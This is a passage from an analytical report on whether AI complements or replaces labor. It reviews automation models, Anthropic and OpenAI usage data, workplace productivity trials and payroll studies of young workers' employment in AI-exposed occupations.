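The threshold does not depend on σ, and wages fall steeply in the illustration where σ is only 0.2. A low σ therefore doesn't protect wages after the threshold, so economists who call AI a complement to labor because σ is below one are describing the period before it.

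Investment can postpone the fall in wages. Adding machines to the automated tasks makes the human tasks scarcer again, so wages depend on a race between automation and capital accumulation. Korinek and Suh simulated four versions of it.

| Scenario | Pace of automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year | They rise roughly in line with output, at about 2% a year |
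| Baseline AGI | Machines can do every task within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do every task within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but a long tail remains | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

In both AGI scenarios, output eventually grows by 18% a year while wages stay flat. With the parameters Korinek and Suh chose, wages keep growing in the long run as long as the share of tasks left to people shrinks by less than 18% a year, and they grow fastest when it shrinks by 9%. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. But the bout of automation scenario shows that wages can collapse even if AI never learns to do everything. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) draws the same point from the four scenarios.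 Even a government confident that some work will always need people therefore has reason to worry about the speed of automation.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works out where such an economy ends up. He assumes that AI can in principle do all work, given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, such as producing energy or food. Other work is supplementary, such as crafts or perhaps hospitality. AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, though people may do some of it as well. If all work is a bottleneck, output becomes

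Y = A × (Q + human work measured in computing power)

where Q is the computing power of all machines and A is the output that each unit of it produces. A worker earns the value of the computing power that the worker saves. Suppose that replacing an hour of a lawyer's work would use computing power that could otherwise produce $30 of output. The lawyer earns $30 an hour. If the economy builds ten times as many data centers, output grows almost tenfold, and the lawyer still earns $30.

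In that economy, more AI no longer raises the demand for workers, but it doesn't lower wages either, so at the margin it is neither a complement to labor nor a substitute for it. Labor's share of income falls toward zero only because all other income grows.

Restrepo also shows that, in his model, total wages would still be higher than before AI existed, even after collapsing from their peak. If they were lower, a group of workers could set up a zone without AI, produce what they used to produce, and be better off. One weakness of the proof is that it assumes computing power and labor are the only scarce resources, whereas a real zone without AI would have to compete with AI companies for land and energy. Another is that it compares the end state with an economy that has no AI or computers. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo, point out that the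 move from today's partial automation to full automation could still leave workers worse off. They add that the owners of AI might gain enough political power to pay workers less than the value of their work.

### What would keep people's work scarce

For AI to keep complementing labor as it approaches this limit, people's work must stay scarce. Limited computing power, work that only people can do, or new tasks could keep it scarce.

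Computing power is scarce today. Restrepo cites an estimate of about 10^21 operations per second for all the world's computers, and 10^16 to 10^18 for a human brain. By those figures, all computers match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains, in a world of about eight billion people. The comparison is rough, because the estimate of computing capacity dates from 2023 and AI may need far less computation than a brain for the same job. Still, it suggests why a task that AI can do may not yet be worth giving to it. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of computer vision estimating that people would remain the cheaper option for many tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

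How workers experience the change also depends on what is scarce. If computing power is the constraint, wages adjust gradually as machines take over each task. If the constraint is knowing how to automate a task, firms can switch as soon as someone finds out, and the people who did it can lose a large part of their pay at once. But scarce computing power only delays the limit and makes the transition to it more gradual. Once AI does all the bottleneck work, scarce computing power puts a floor under wages but doesn't make them grow.

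If there is enough work that customers or societies want done by people, labor stays scarce and wages can keep rising even after AI is able to do everything. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, since nobody would pay to watch a machine win a race the way they pay to watch a person. Korinek and Suh mention priests, judges and lawmakers, whose work societies may choose to keep human. Customers might also spend a larger share of their money on such work as they get richer.

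Restrepo is skeptical and asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked a human touch. If not, medical work stays human only while AI is too expensive, and the cost of replacing the doctor caps the doctor's pay. Korinek and Juelfs, in work that Korinek and Suh draw on, think that even keeping human judges may be hard to justify if AI becomes demonstrably fairer. A lot therefore depends on how many services people value because a person provides them, and better AI could change those preferences.

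Governments could also reserve work for humans by law. In Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, a government that wanted the highest wage growth would start holding back automation after about 14 years. Wages would then keep rising instead of collapsing. The economy would lose little output at first, but eventually it would give up almost all the output it could have had. Voters might prefer to allow the automation and share the proceeds.

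Optimism about jobs usually rests on new tasks, which have appeared after every earlier wave of automation. But the claim that new tasks always raise demand for labor applies only to tasks that people do. Korinek and Suh argue that new jobs only recombine small pieces of work that already exist. Writing prompts for AI is a new job, but it consists of deciding what you want, writing it down, reading the result and judging whether to try again. If AI can already do each of these, it can do the new job as soon as the job exists. Acemoglu and Restrepo's account of new tasks assumes that people have an advantage in them. This assumption was safe for looms and spreadsheets, which could not learn new tasks, but it is much less safe for AI that can learn new work as quickly as people do.

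## What usage records and controlled trials show

AI companies keep records of what people ask their models to do, and researchers have run trials that give AI to some workers but not others. Both are better evidence about the present than executives' forecasts. But they cover conversations and workers' output, while the claim that AI complements labor is about how many workers employers want and what they pay them.

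### How Anthropic classifies conversations

The most detailed public records are in the Anthropic Economic Index. Its first release, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin et al., 2025), analyzed over four million conversations from individual accounts on Claude.ai, the chat version of Claude. Claude matched the conversations to work tasks in the O*NET database and assigned them to one of five modes of interaction.

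| Mode | What happens | Example | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | The user hands over a task with minimal back-and-forth | Formatting technical documentation | Automation |
| Feedback loop | Claude does the task and the user reports the results | Fixing a script as the user passes on each new error | Automation |
| Task iteration | The user and Claude refine something together | Drafting a marketing strategy, then adding metrics | Augmentation |
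| Learning | The user asks for an explanation | How neural networks work | Augmentation |
| Validation | The user asks Claude to check finished work | Reviewing a database query | Augmentation |

Later releases kept these modes and added business use. Companies and developers can build Claude into their own software through its application programming interface (API). A program then sends the requests, and often no person reads the reply.

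| Release | Period of data | Augmentation, Claude.ai | Automation, Claude.ai | Automation, API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | December 2024 and January 2025 | 57% | 43% | Not covered |
| March 2025 | February and March 2025 | 57% | About 43% | Not covered |
| September 2025 | August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 77% |
| January 2026 | November 2025 | 52% | 45% | About 75% |
| March 2026 | February 2026 | 53% | Not stated | Sharply lower, no figure |

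The shares stop adding up to 100% because some conversations fit none of the modes. In the second release, Anthropic (2025) found the balance between automation and augmentation unchanged, although learning had risen from about 23% to 28% of conversations. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) then found that directive conversations had risen from 27% to 39% since the first release, and that automation had overtaken augmentation for the first time. In its January 2026 release, Anthropic (2026) reported a partial reversal and thought new features such as persistent memory might explain it. The 53% for February 2026 comes from PPC Land, a trade publication. The latest release, from June 2026, focuses on what Claude produces and what users expect from AI, and gives no overall split between automation and augmentation.

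In four of these five releases, people using Claude.ai mostly collaborated with AI, while businesses that use the API mostly delegate. In August 2025, only 12% of API records counted as augmentation, and automation was the more common pattern in 97% of the tasks that Appel and colleagues examined. By November, office and administrative work, including email management, document processing and scheduling, had risen to 13% of API traffic. Clerical jobs are also the ones finance chiefs expect to shrink.

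### Why the augmentation share is weak evidence

The labels don't show who would have done the work without Claude. Handa and colleagues found that advice on digestive health was among the conversations most often labeled as learning, which counts as augmentation. But a patient who gets that advice from Claude and skips an appointment with a dietitian has replaced some of the dietitian's work. Validation conversations were almost all about translation, and someone who asks Claude to check a translation may no longer need a second translator.

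A similar caution applies to occupations. In the March 2025 release, copywriters' tasks had the highest share of task iteration, at about 58%, while translators' tasks were among the most directive. By these labels, AI augments copywriters and automates translators. But del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that demand for both writing and translation fell on online freelance markets. The comparison is loose because freelance writing covers more than copywriting, but in this case the augmentation label did not correspond to steady demand.

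The categories are also hard to tell apart. Anthropic (2026) classifies a user who asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual as an example of a feedback loop, which counts as automation. In the table above, a user who asks for a marketing strategy and then for some metrics is an example of task iteration, which counts as augmentation. Two careful readers could easily classify the same conversation differently.

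Two models can classify the same conversations differently. When Appel and colleagues classified the August 2025 conversations with one version of Claude, 49% counted as automation, and with an older version 45% did. The reported automation share also fell four points between August and November, and Anthropic changed the classifying model in between. Anthropic says such changes tend to have modest effects, but a modest effect could account for a four-point fall.

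In November 2025, 46% of Claude.ai conversations were for work, and the rest were personal or for coursework. Students' requests for explanations raise the augmentation share but are not evidence about employers.

People have also been moving some of their work off Claude.ai. In its March 2026 release, Anthropic (2026) described coding tasks shifting to the API, where its coding agent, Claude Code, had grown to a large share of the traffic. This shift can lower Claude.ai's automation share even if nobody delegates any less. In a hypothetical case where 50 of 100 Claude.ai conversations are automated and 20 of those move to Claude Code, the share falls from 50% to 38% (30 of 80). The amount of back-and-forth also differs greatly between products. In the June 2026 data, the median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session that produced one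 had a single human prompt.

Each API record is one request and one reply, sometimes from the middle of a longer session, and Claude Code splits a job into many small calls. The sharp fall in API automation in February 2026 may therefore reflect how software divides up a job more than a change in how much work businesses delegate.

A high automation share is also weak evidence of job losses. A company might use the API to answer customers at night, when nobody did before. Handa and colleagues add that people may edit Claude's answers outside the chat, which would make some automated use more collaborative than it looks.

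Anthropic sometimes draws conclusions that its conversation data can't support. The June release found that on tasks from high-wage occupations, Claude produces 1.34 times as much per turn as on tasks from low-wage occupations, and users take 1.53 times as many turns. Anthropic took people's continued involvement in the most valuable work as a sign that Claude adds to their labor more than it displaces it. But a marketing manager who exchanges many messages with Claude may be doing work that used to occupy a manager and two assistants, and the usage record wouldn't show that the assistants are gone.

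Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 users to their Claude sessions and found that those who delegated the most to Claude were the most optimistic about their own pay and job security. Only 10% of respondents thought it likely that they would lose their own job within a year, but more than a third put the chance that a junior colleague would lose theirs above 60%. The respondents chose to use Claude and to answer the survey, and about 30% worked in computing, so they aren't typical workers.

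### OpenAI sorts the same kind of use differently

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's main usage study, covers consumer accounts and sorts messages by intent. About 49% of messages were "asking" for information or advice, 40% were "doing", where the user wanted ChatGPT to produce something, and 11% were "expressing". Among work-related messages, 56% were "doing".

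In mid-2025, most use of ChatGPT at work was automation if doing counts as automation and asking as augmentation, while use of Claude.ai was split about evenly between the two. But writing was the most common use of ChatGPT at work, and about two-thirds of writing messages asked it to change text the user had supplied, for example by editing or translating it. Anthropic's classifier might label an edit as directive, task iteration or validation, depending on the conversation. The two companies' figures can't be combined or ranked, and neither company observed what happened to the people who used to do the editing.

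### Trials of AI at work

Trials can measure how much more a worker gets done with AI than without it, which usage records can't. Two early studies shaped the debate. In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,179 customer support agents at a software company that introduced an AI assistant to different teams at different times. The assistant suggested replies, like the tool at Udacity. Agents with access resolved 14% more issues per hour on average. Novices and low-skilled agents gained 34%, and the most experienced gained almost nothing. In an online experiment published in *Science* the same year, Noy and Zhang gave professionals short writing tasks, and those with ChatGPT took 40% less time and received 18% higher grades for quality.

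Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found productivity gains of 15 to 30% in field experiments, compared with 20 to 60% in controlled trials, and even smaller gains in studies of companies that had adopted AI on their own. They also note that more than 70% of the experiments used simple, well-defined tasks, and that novices' gains on such tasks may partly reflect "passive pasting", or submitting AI output unchanged. A novice who does this looks much more productive in a trial, but an employer could get the same text from the AI without the novice.

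Software development has the most trials, and their results conflict. Cui, Demirer and colleagues combined three field experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. They found that access to an AI coding assistant raised the number of completed tasks by about 26%, with larger gains for less experienced developers. In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found instead that AI slowed developers down. METR collected 246 real tasks from 16 experienced developers, who had worked on their open-source projects for about five years on average, and randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task.

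In METR's study, developers took 19% longer when they used AI. They had expected it to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. The sample was small, and the developers knew their code unusually well, which left less for AI to add. The more lasting lesson is that they misjudged AI's effect on their speed. In Anthropic's June survey, 86% of users said AI made them faster, but surveys of this kind can't distinguish a real gain from a mistaken impression.

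METR began a follow-up with newer tools in August 2025 and published the first results in February 2026. Developers who returned from the first study now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an uncertainty range from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took an estimated 4% less, and their range also included no effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, so the trial lost many of the tasks where AI would have helped most. Some also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure the time spent on each task.

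A finding from early 2025 showed that AI slowed experts down by 19%, but within about a year AI was probably speeding them up. It also became harder to find people willing to be in the control group. Coding agents have improved since then, so the 19% slowdown is not a current estimate.

Procter & Gamble hosted a trial that bears more directly on staffing. For *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave 776 of its professionals real product-development problems. Some worked alone and some in pairs of one commercial and one technical specialist, with or without AI. Individuals with AI produced solutions about as good as those of pairs without it. The researchers emphasized that AI can supply some of the benefits of teamwork, but a manager could also conclude that one person can now do the work of two. (The job cuts that the company announced in 2026 are in product supply,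 not product development.)

Productivity trials are also too short to measure what workers stop learning. In January 2026 Shen and Tamkin, two researchers working with Anthropic, published a trial in which 52 mostly junior software engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant finished slightly sooner, though the difference could be due to chance, and then scored 50% on a quiz about the library, against 67% for those without. Among those with the assistant, engineers who asked it to explain things did better than those who simply took its code. In the June survey, by contrast, people who delegated heavily said they were learning as much as everyone else. The quiz is better evidence than these self-reports, though it tested only one session with one library.

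### Whether a person adds anything to the AI

Most trials compare workers who have AI with workers who don't. An employer considering automation needs to compare a worker using AI with AI alone. If the pair does better, the worker adds value. If AI does better alone, the employer is paying for someone who makes the result worse, though the law or the customer may still require a person.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combination beat people alone by a wide margin, a result that supports talk of augmentation. But it did worse than whichever was better alone, people or AI, by about a quarter of a standard deviation on average. The losses came mainly in decision tasks, such as classifying images or forecasting demand, while the combination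 tended to gain in tasks that involved creating something.

Adding AI improved results on tasks where people outperformed it, but adding a person lowered results where the AI was better, probably because people overrode the AI when it was right and accepted its answer when it was wrong. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so most of them used much weaker AI than today's. As AI improves, adding a person lowers results on more tasks, unless people also get better at knowing when to step in.

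Later medical studies had mixed results. In a 2024 trial of 50 physicians published in JAMA Network Open, Goh and colleagues found that doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult diagnostic cases and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. In a second trial, published in Nature Medicine in 2025, 92 physicians decided how to manage patients' care. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it, but about the same as GPT-4 alone, so they added nothing measurable to its performance. The doctors in this trial may have learned to use GPT-4's advice, or the task may have suited it better.

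*Building Medical Superintelligence* describes a study Microsoft published in Science in October 2026, in which its system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the AI was right 83% of the time and the physicians, who could consult reference materials, 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the AI was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%. These figures compare the AI with doctors working without it, but given the 47-point gap on the hard cases, a doctor using the AI would have far more chances to make its diagnoses worse than to improve them.

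Doctors also examine patients, calm them down and persuade them to take their medicine, none of which a simulated patient needs. This work, along with licensing that keeps doctors in the process, is a good reason to expect hospitals to go on employing them. The reason usually given is different: that a doctor and AI together make better decisions than either could alone.

People may add more by choosing the work and checking it. Wu and colleagues suggest that employers can safely delegate more when a qualified person can inspect the output, errors are reversible and little is at stake. But checking requires skills that people lose without practice. High-volume, well-defined tasks are the easiest to delegate, but junior staff learn to judge the output by doing them. If a company delegates these tasks, the person who signs off on the AI's work in ten years may not be able to tell when it is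 wrong.

Anthropic's own staff have reached the limit of how much AI work they can check. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August 2026 the AI agents employees worked with interactively logged six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their week to read everything their agents produced, and many of them now build tools to monitor the agents for them. Human attention has become the bottleneck, and the task model predicts rising pay for the people who supply it as long as their checking is worth having.

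### From output per worker to jobs

A controlled trial can't measure how many people a company will employ. During the trial, the employer keeps both the workers with AI and those without it, because the researchers need to compare them. Any decision to hire fewer people comes later and affects the whole company, so it doesn't appear as a difference between the two groups.

As with the Udacity salespeople, everybody keeps their hours only if demand grows as much as output per worker. By the trials' figures, demand would have to grow 14% for customer support and 26% for software, and it would have to double for product ideas where one person with AI matches a pair. Whether it grows that much depends on prices and how strongly demand responds to them, which the trials don't measure. A company might also choose to use the time saved to improve quality, shorten hours or do work it had put off.

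Anthropic is a useful case because researchers could see both productivity and hiring. Its staff produced more code per person, closed more sales per representative and processed more contracts as they adopted AI agents, and Wilmers and colleagues found that the same employees' output rose over time. Junior technical positions made up a smaller share of the jobs it was hiring for, and hiring managers put more weight on judgment and autonomy and less on technical knowledge. A smaller share doesn't necessarily mean fewer junior jobs at a company that is growing quickly, but most employers aren't growing like that, and the same change in priorities would probably reduce the number of junior jobs they offer.

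Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews about how 58 companies that use Claude were adapting to it. Interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring. These companies are Anthropic's customers, and interviews can't establish that AI caused the change. But Anthropic has little commercial reason to publicize reduced hiring, and the finding fits what finance chiefs said anonymously. A trial at any of these companies could have shown large gains for every participant without detecting the drop in hiring, because it would not have included the people the company didn't hire.

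## What payroll and administrative records show

Payroll records can capture reductions in hiring that a trial misses. If many employers hire fewer people for a kind of work, the number of people doing it falls, or grows more slowly than it otherwise would. Economists who use these records mostly agree that national employment has held up, but they disagree about why some parts of the job market are weak, because the records don't show why a firm decided not to hire.

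### The Stanford payroll study

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for US firms with over 26 million workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied the firms that appear in ADP's records every month from January 2021 to June 2026, a sample of 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. They divided occupations into five groups by their AI exposure scores from *GPTs are GPTs* and tracked employment by age from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

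The records show no widespread job losses. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6% by June 2026, and by about 4% in the group of occupations most exposed to AI. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 2%, while employment of every older age group grew.

That 2% combines two opposite trends. Since 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds has fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and risen by about 10% in the other three. The exposed occupations therefore employ about 19% fewer young workers than they would if they had kept pace with the others (89 instead of 110 for every 100 employed in 2022).

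By the same measure the shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Earlier versions of the study reported 13% and then 16%, but those figures came from a statistical model that adjusted for shocks to individual firms, so they can't be compared directly with the 19%.

Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%, similar to growth in less exposed occupations. This matters because other shocks to the exposed occupations, such as a bad year for software companies, should have hurt older staff too.

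The shortfall comes from employers hiring fewer young workers rather than pushing out more of those they had. Finance chiefs and Anthropic's customers have also described cutting back on hiring. After 2022, American firms hired less and also lost fewer people. The rate at which young workers left highly exposed jobs fell at least as much as it did in the least exposed jobs. A 22-year-old applying for a job in an exposed occupation therefore faces a much harder search, though a 25-year-old already working in one may have noticed nothing.

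Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's labels for Claude conversations to test whether it matters how people use AI. They compared occupations by share of automating use, share of complementary use and total use, including all three measures in the same analysis. Where the automating share was one standard deviation higher (roughly the gap between a typical occupation and a fairly automated one), employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew by 9.8 percentage points less. The difference was 3.6 points for those aged 26 to 30 and close to zero for those over 50. A higher share of complementary use made no clear difference for young workers, but it was associated with about 2.4 points more growth for workers aged 41 to 49.

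This result comes closest to a direct test of the official claim, which it partly supports. Complementary use goes with slightly more jobs for older workers, but not for younger ones. The result for automating use held up with newer Claude data. But the labels "complementary" and "automating" describe conversations with one company's product, and *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* found similar unemployment risks for both kinds of use.

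Pay has moved much less than employment. Among people who stayed at the same firm, base pay grew a little more slowly in jobs exposed to AI, at all ages. Starting pay for young new hires shows no obvious relationship with exposure. ADP's base pay figures leave out bonuses, overtime and company shares, which matter most in the well-paid jobs that AI affects most. Employers also rarely cut wages, so they may adjust hiring first and pay later.

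### Whether AI caused the gap

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) write in their plain-language summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, that they can't yet say definitively whether AI is causing these changes. They give several reasons for caution, some of them serious.

Employment of young workers in the most and least exposed occupations was already diverging before ChatGPT. During the pandemic, the most exposed occupations, which are mostly office jobs, gained on the least exposed, by about 13 percentage points by mid-2020. They have since lost about 30 points relative to the least exposed. The first 13, which reversed the pandemic gain, were lost by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and the other 17 or so afterwards.

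Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a simple correction would have stopped at the old level, whereas this decline has continued for more than three years, long after interest rates peaked. This is a good argument against temporary causes, but lasting changes other than AI could also explain the decline. AI is also a more plausible explanation for the widening since 2025 than for the start of the decline. Young workers' employment started to lag at the beginning of 2023, when few employers could have reorganized their hiring around a chatbot that was a few months old.

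Education is the biggest problem in comparing exposed with unexposed jobs. College graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any of the least exposed occupations, so the comparison is largely between graduate jobs and other jobs. The table shows how much less employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew in the most exposed group of occupations than in the least exposed, after adjusting for other possible causes.

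| Adjustment | Firms observed since 2018 | Firms observed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 points | 19.3 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points | 17.4 points |
| Working from home | 15.2 points | 18.5 points |
| Share of college graduates | 9.1 points (weak evidence) | 5.9 points (could be chance) |
| All three | 8.0 points (could be chance) | 5.1 points (could be chance) |

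The drop from about 18 points to 9 could mean that AI is best at the kind of knowledge colleges teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect. It could also mean that something else hurt young graduates, such as pandemic disruptions to their schooling. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two figures as a range.

They also looked at graduate and non-graduate occupations separately, and neither AI nor a weak job market for graduates fully explains the results. In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, employment among workers up to age 30 fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed. A weak job market for graduates can't explain that. In occupations where more than 70% have degrees, employment fell overall and exposure made much less difference, which one would not expect if AI were the main cause.

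The gap is also much smaller in national data. The American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the Census Bureau, shows a gap of 2.2 points between 2022 and 2024, with a range of uncertainty that includes zero. The ADP sample shows 13.2 points over the same period. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, with gaps of more than 20 points in both. They differ on education, health care and public administration, where the survey shows exposed young workers doing far better than unexposed ones. The Census Bureau's recent changes to how it weights the survey may explain part of the difference.

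The ADP sample includes only firms that ADP served throughout the period, and few of them are very small. A graduate who takes an exposed job at a new startup instead of an old bank would not be counted in the sample.

In *Young workers' employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, Atkinson and Yamco of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas used the monthly survey behind the official unemployment rate. They also found a decline, but a small one. The employment share of workers aged 20 to 24 in the most exposed third of occupations fell from 16.4% in November 2022 to 15.5% in September 2025. Even if each of those lost jobs had left someone unemployed, the national unemployment rate would have risen by only 0.1 percentage points.

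They also found that the decline came from people entering the labor force, who became less likely to find an exposed job in their first month of looking. Layoffs had not increased. Official unemployment figures by occupation can't show this, because the survey records unemployed people under their last job. A computer science graduate who never finds a programming job and last worked in a café counts as an unemployed café worker.

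Remote work is the main rival explanation whose effects would last as long as AI's. Jobs that people can do from home overlap heavily with jobs exposed to AI, and a firm whose staff are rarely in the office may prefer people who need no training. Lambert and Schindler, two economists who studied professional profiles on social media and job ads, found that accounting for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed their method as closely as they could with payroll data and found that the link remained. Both results may be right for their data, and nobody has yet explained the difference.

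Two results point toward AI as a cause. The decline differs clearly by age and follows the use of AI to automate work, a pattern that interest rates or remote work wouldn't obviously produce. The decline among young workers in the most exposed jobs is also steepest, at about 19%, in the states with the most Claude use per worker. Those states may differ in other ways, such as having more technology firms, so the state result is suggestive at most.

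AI probably explains a growing part of the shortfall. But 19% is the whole gap between two kinds of occupation, and AI's share could be much smaller.

### Studies that find little effect

The strongest evidence against AI as the cause comes from Denmark. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including software developers, customer support staff, accountants and journalists. Statistics Denmark linked the answers to government records of each person's pay and hours, which let the researchers compare chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT appeared.

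They found no difference in earnings, hours or wages by December 2024, and they could rule out average effects larger than 2% in either direction. This held even for people who used chatbots every day and for those who said they had become much more productive. None of the 11 occupations showed a significant effect.

As in the Stanford study, young workers' employment in occupations exposed to AI fell in Denmark. But it fell just as much at workplaces that did not encourage chatbot use as at those that did. If AI were replacing these workers, the decline should have been steeper where employers had adopted it.

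The comparison has some weaknesses. Even where employers offered no encouragement, tools or training, about 40% of workers had used a chatbot at work, so the comparison group included many AI users. A firm might also stop hiring juniors because it expects to use AI later, and that decline would look unrelated to adoption. A firm that adopts AI can take customers from one that doesn't, and the resulting job losses at the second firm would not be counted as an effect of AI. The data also stop at the end of 2024, before AI agents that can finish long tasks by themselves were common.

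Humlum and Vestergaard did find changes within jobs. At workplaces with no AI program, about 8% of chatbot users had taken on new tasks because of AI, compared with about 17% where employers had one. These tasks included drafting with AI, checking its output and writing rules for its use. According to the theory, new tasks raise demand for labor, and they may do so eventually, but over two years they had no visible effect on any group's average pay.

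*The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) examines US job postings and how often people lost their jobs. It uses exposure scores to predict how many workers in each occupation would use AI, then tests whether occupations with more predicted use did worse after ChatGPT's release. It predicts AI use instead of measuring it because firms in trouble may adopt AI to save money, which would make AI appear to cause trouble that came before it.

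For each ten-point increase in predicted use, job postings fell by 2.7% and the share of workers who became unemployed each month rose by 0.14 percentage points, though both changes could be due to chance. Hartley and colleagues fairly conclude that the data rule out anything like the mass displacement people fear. But the data don't rule out smaller effects that would still matter a great deal. The range for the monthly share extends to an increase of 0.37 points, on a base of about 1.1%, which would mean a third more people becoming unemployed each month.

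Their postings data end in February 2025 and don't separate young workers from older ones. They also find no rise in layoffs, which matches what Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in the Stanford study.

Hartley and colleagues got a very different result when they used an exposure score built by Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, two economists at Anthropic. Each ten-point increase in predicted use was associated with an 11% fall in postings, which is unlikely to be due to chance. They discount this result because Anthropic's score relies largely on actual use of Claude, so it is open to the problem they were trying to avoid. Their objection is reasonable, though a score based on actual use may also be better at identifying the jobs where AI is doing the work. McKinsey's *Rethinking early-career talent in the agentic organization* summarizes Anthropic's March 2026 research as showing limited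 effects on overall unemployment but slower hiring of younger workers into some exposed roles. These findings are closer to the Stanford team's than to the Danish team's.

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, takes the broadest view, measuring how quickly the mix of occupations in the whole workforce is changing. Mass automation should change that mix by moving people out of the jobs at risk. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* described the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release as mostly stable. The lab's latest analysis, from October 2026, again found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

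Data on the national mix of occupations are good evidence against mass displacement but weak evidence about young workers. In the ADP sample, 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed groups of occupations made up less than 6% of all employees. An 11% fall in their number amounts to well under 1% of jobs, which would be easy to miss in the national data.

Recent graduates should be the group most likely to show an effect, but their unemployment has not shown one so far. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) covers June to August 2026, when many graduates were looking for their first job. Their unemployment did not spike compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking added nearly two percentage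 points to the rate, but this broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either. In *Class of 2026*, the Economic Policy Institute notes that unemployment has risen over three years for young people both with and without degrees, and infers that AI is probably not the main reason.

These findings are compatible with the Stanford gap if young people who can't get exposed jobs take other ones. In the ADP sample, growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the decline in exposed ones, which is why total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 2%. A graduate who wanted to be an analyst and now manages a shop is still employed. Whether that counts as AI failing to replace workers depends a lot on how much the other jobs pay.

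The dates of the data also explain some of the disagreement. The Danish records end in December 2024 and the job postings in February 2025. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, whose data run through June 2026, found that the gap grew by four points in the last 11 months. Fairlie and Wu have the newest data and find no effect, so newer data don't resolve the disagreement. But a null result from 2024 is weak evidence about firms that now have much better AI.

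### Wages and the value of experience

If AI complements experienced workers, their pay should rise where experience matters most. Davis tested this for 205 occupations. For each, he calculated an experience premium, the percentage by which experienced workers out-earn beginners. The median premium is 40%. It is below 10% for fast-food cooks and ticket agents and above 100% for lawyers and credit analysts.

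Overall, he found no relationship between AI exposure and wage growth since 2022. But in occupations where experience earned no premium, wage growth was 0.28 percentage points lower when exposure was one standard deviation higher. In occupations with experience premiums in the top tenth, the same difference in exposure was associated with wage growth about 0.2 points higher. In the typical occupation there was no effect.

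This fits the idea that AI replaces book knowledge and makes experience more valuable. Similarly, the Stanford team found that experienced workers' employment grew faster in occupations that depend on skills learned on the job, even after adjusting for education. But the wage effects are small, and part of them may come only from firms hiring fewer beginners, as at the British firms in the TUC's evidence. Davis partly avoids this problem by separating entry-level from experienced wages to calculate the premium, but the wage growth he explains is for the whole occupation.

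Industry figures show the same combination in computer systems design, where employment has fallen by 5% since late 2022 while average weekly wages have risen by 16.7%, compared with 7.5% nationally. Davis points out that if AI were only automating jobs, wages should have fallen along with employment.

### The missing white-collar jobs

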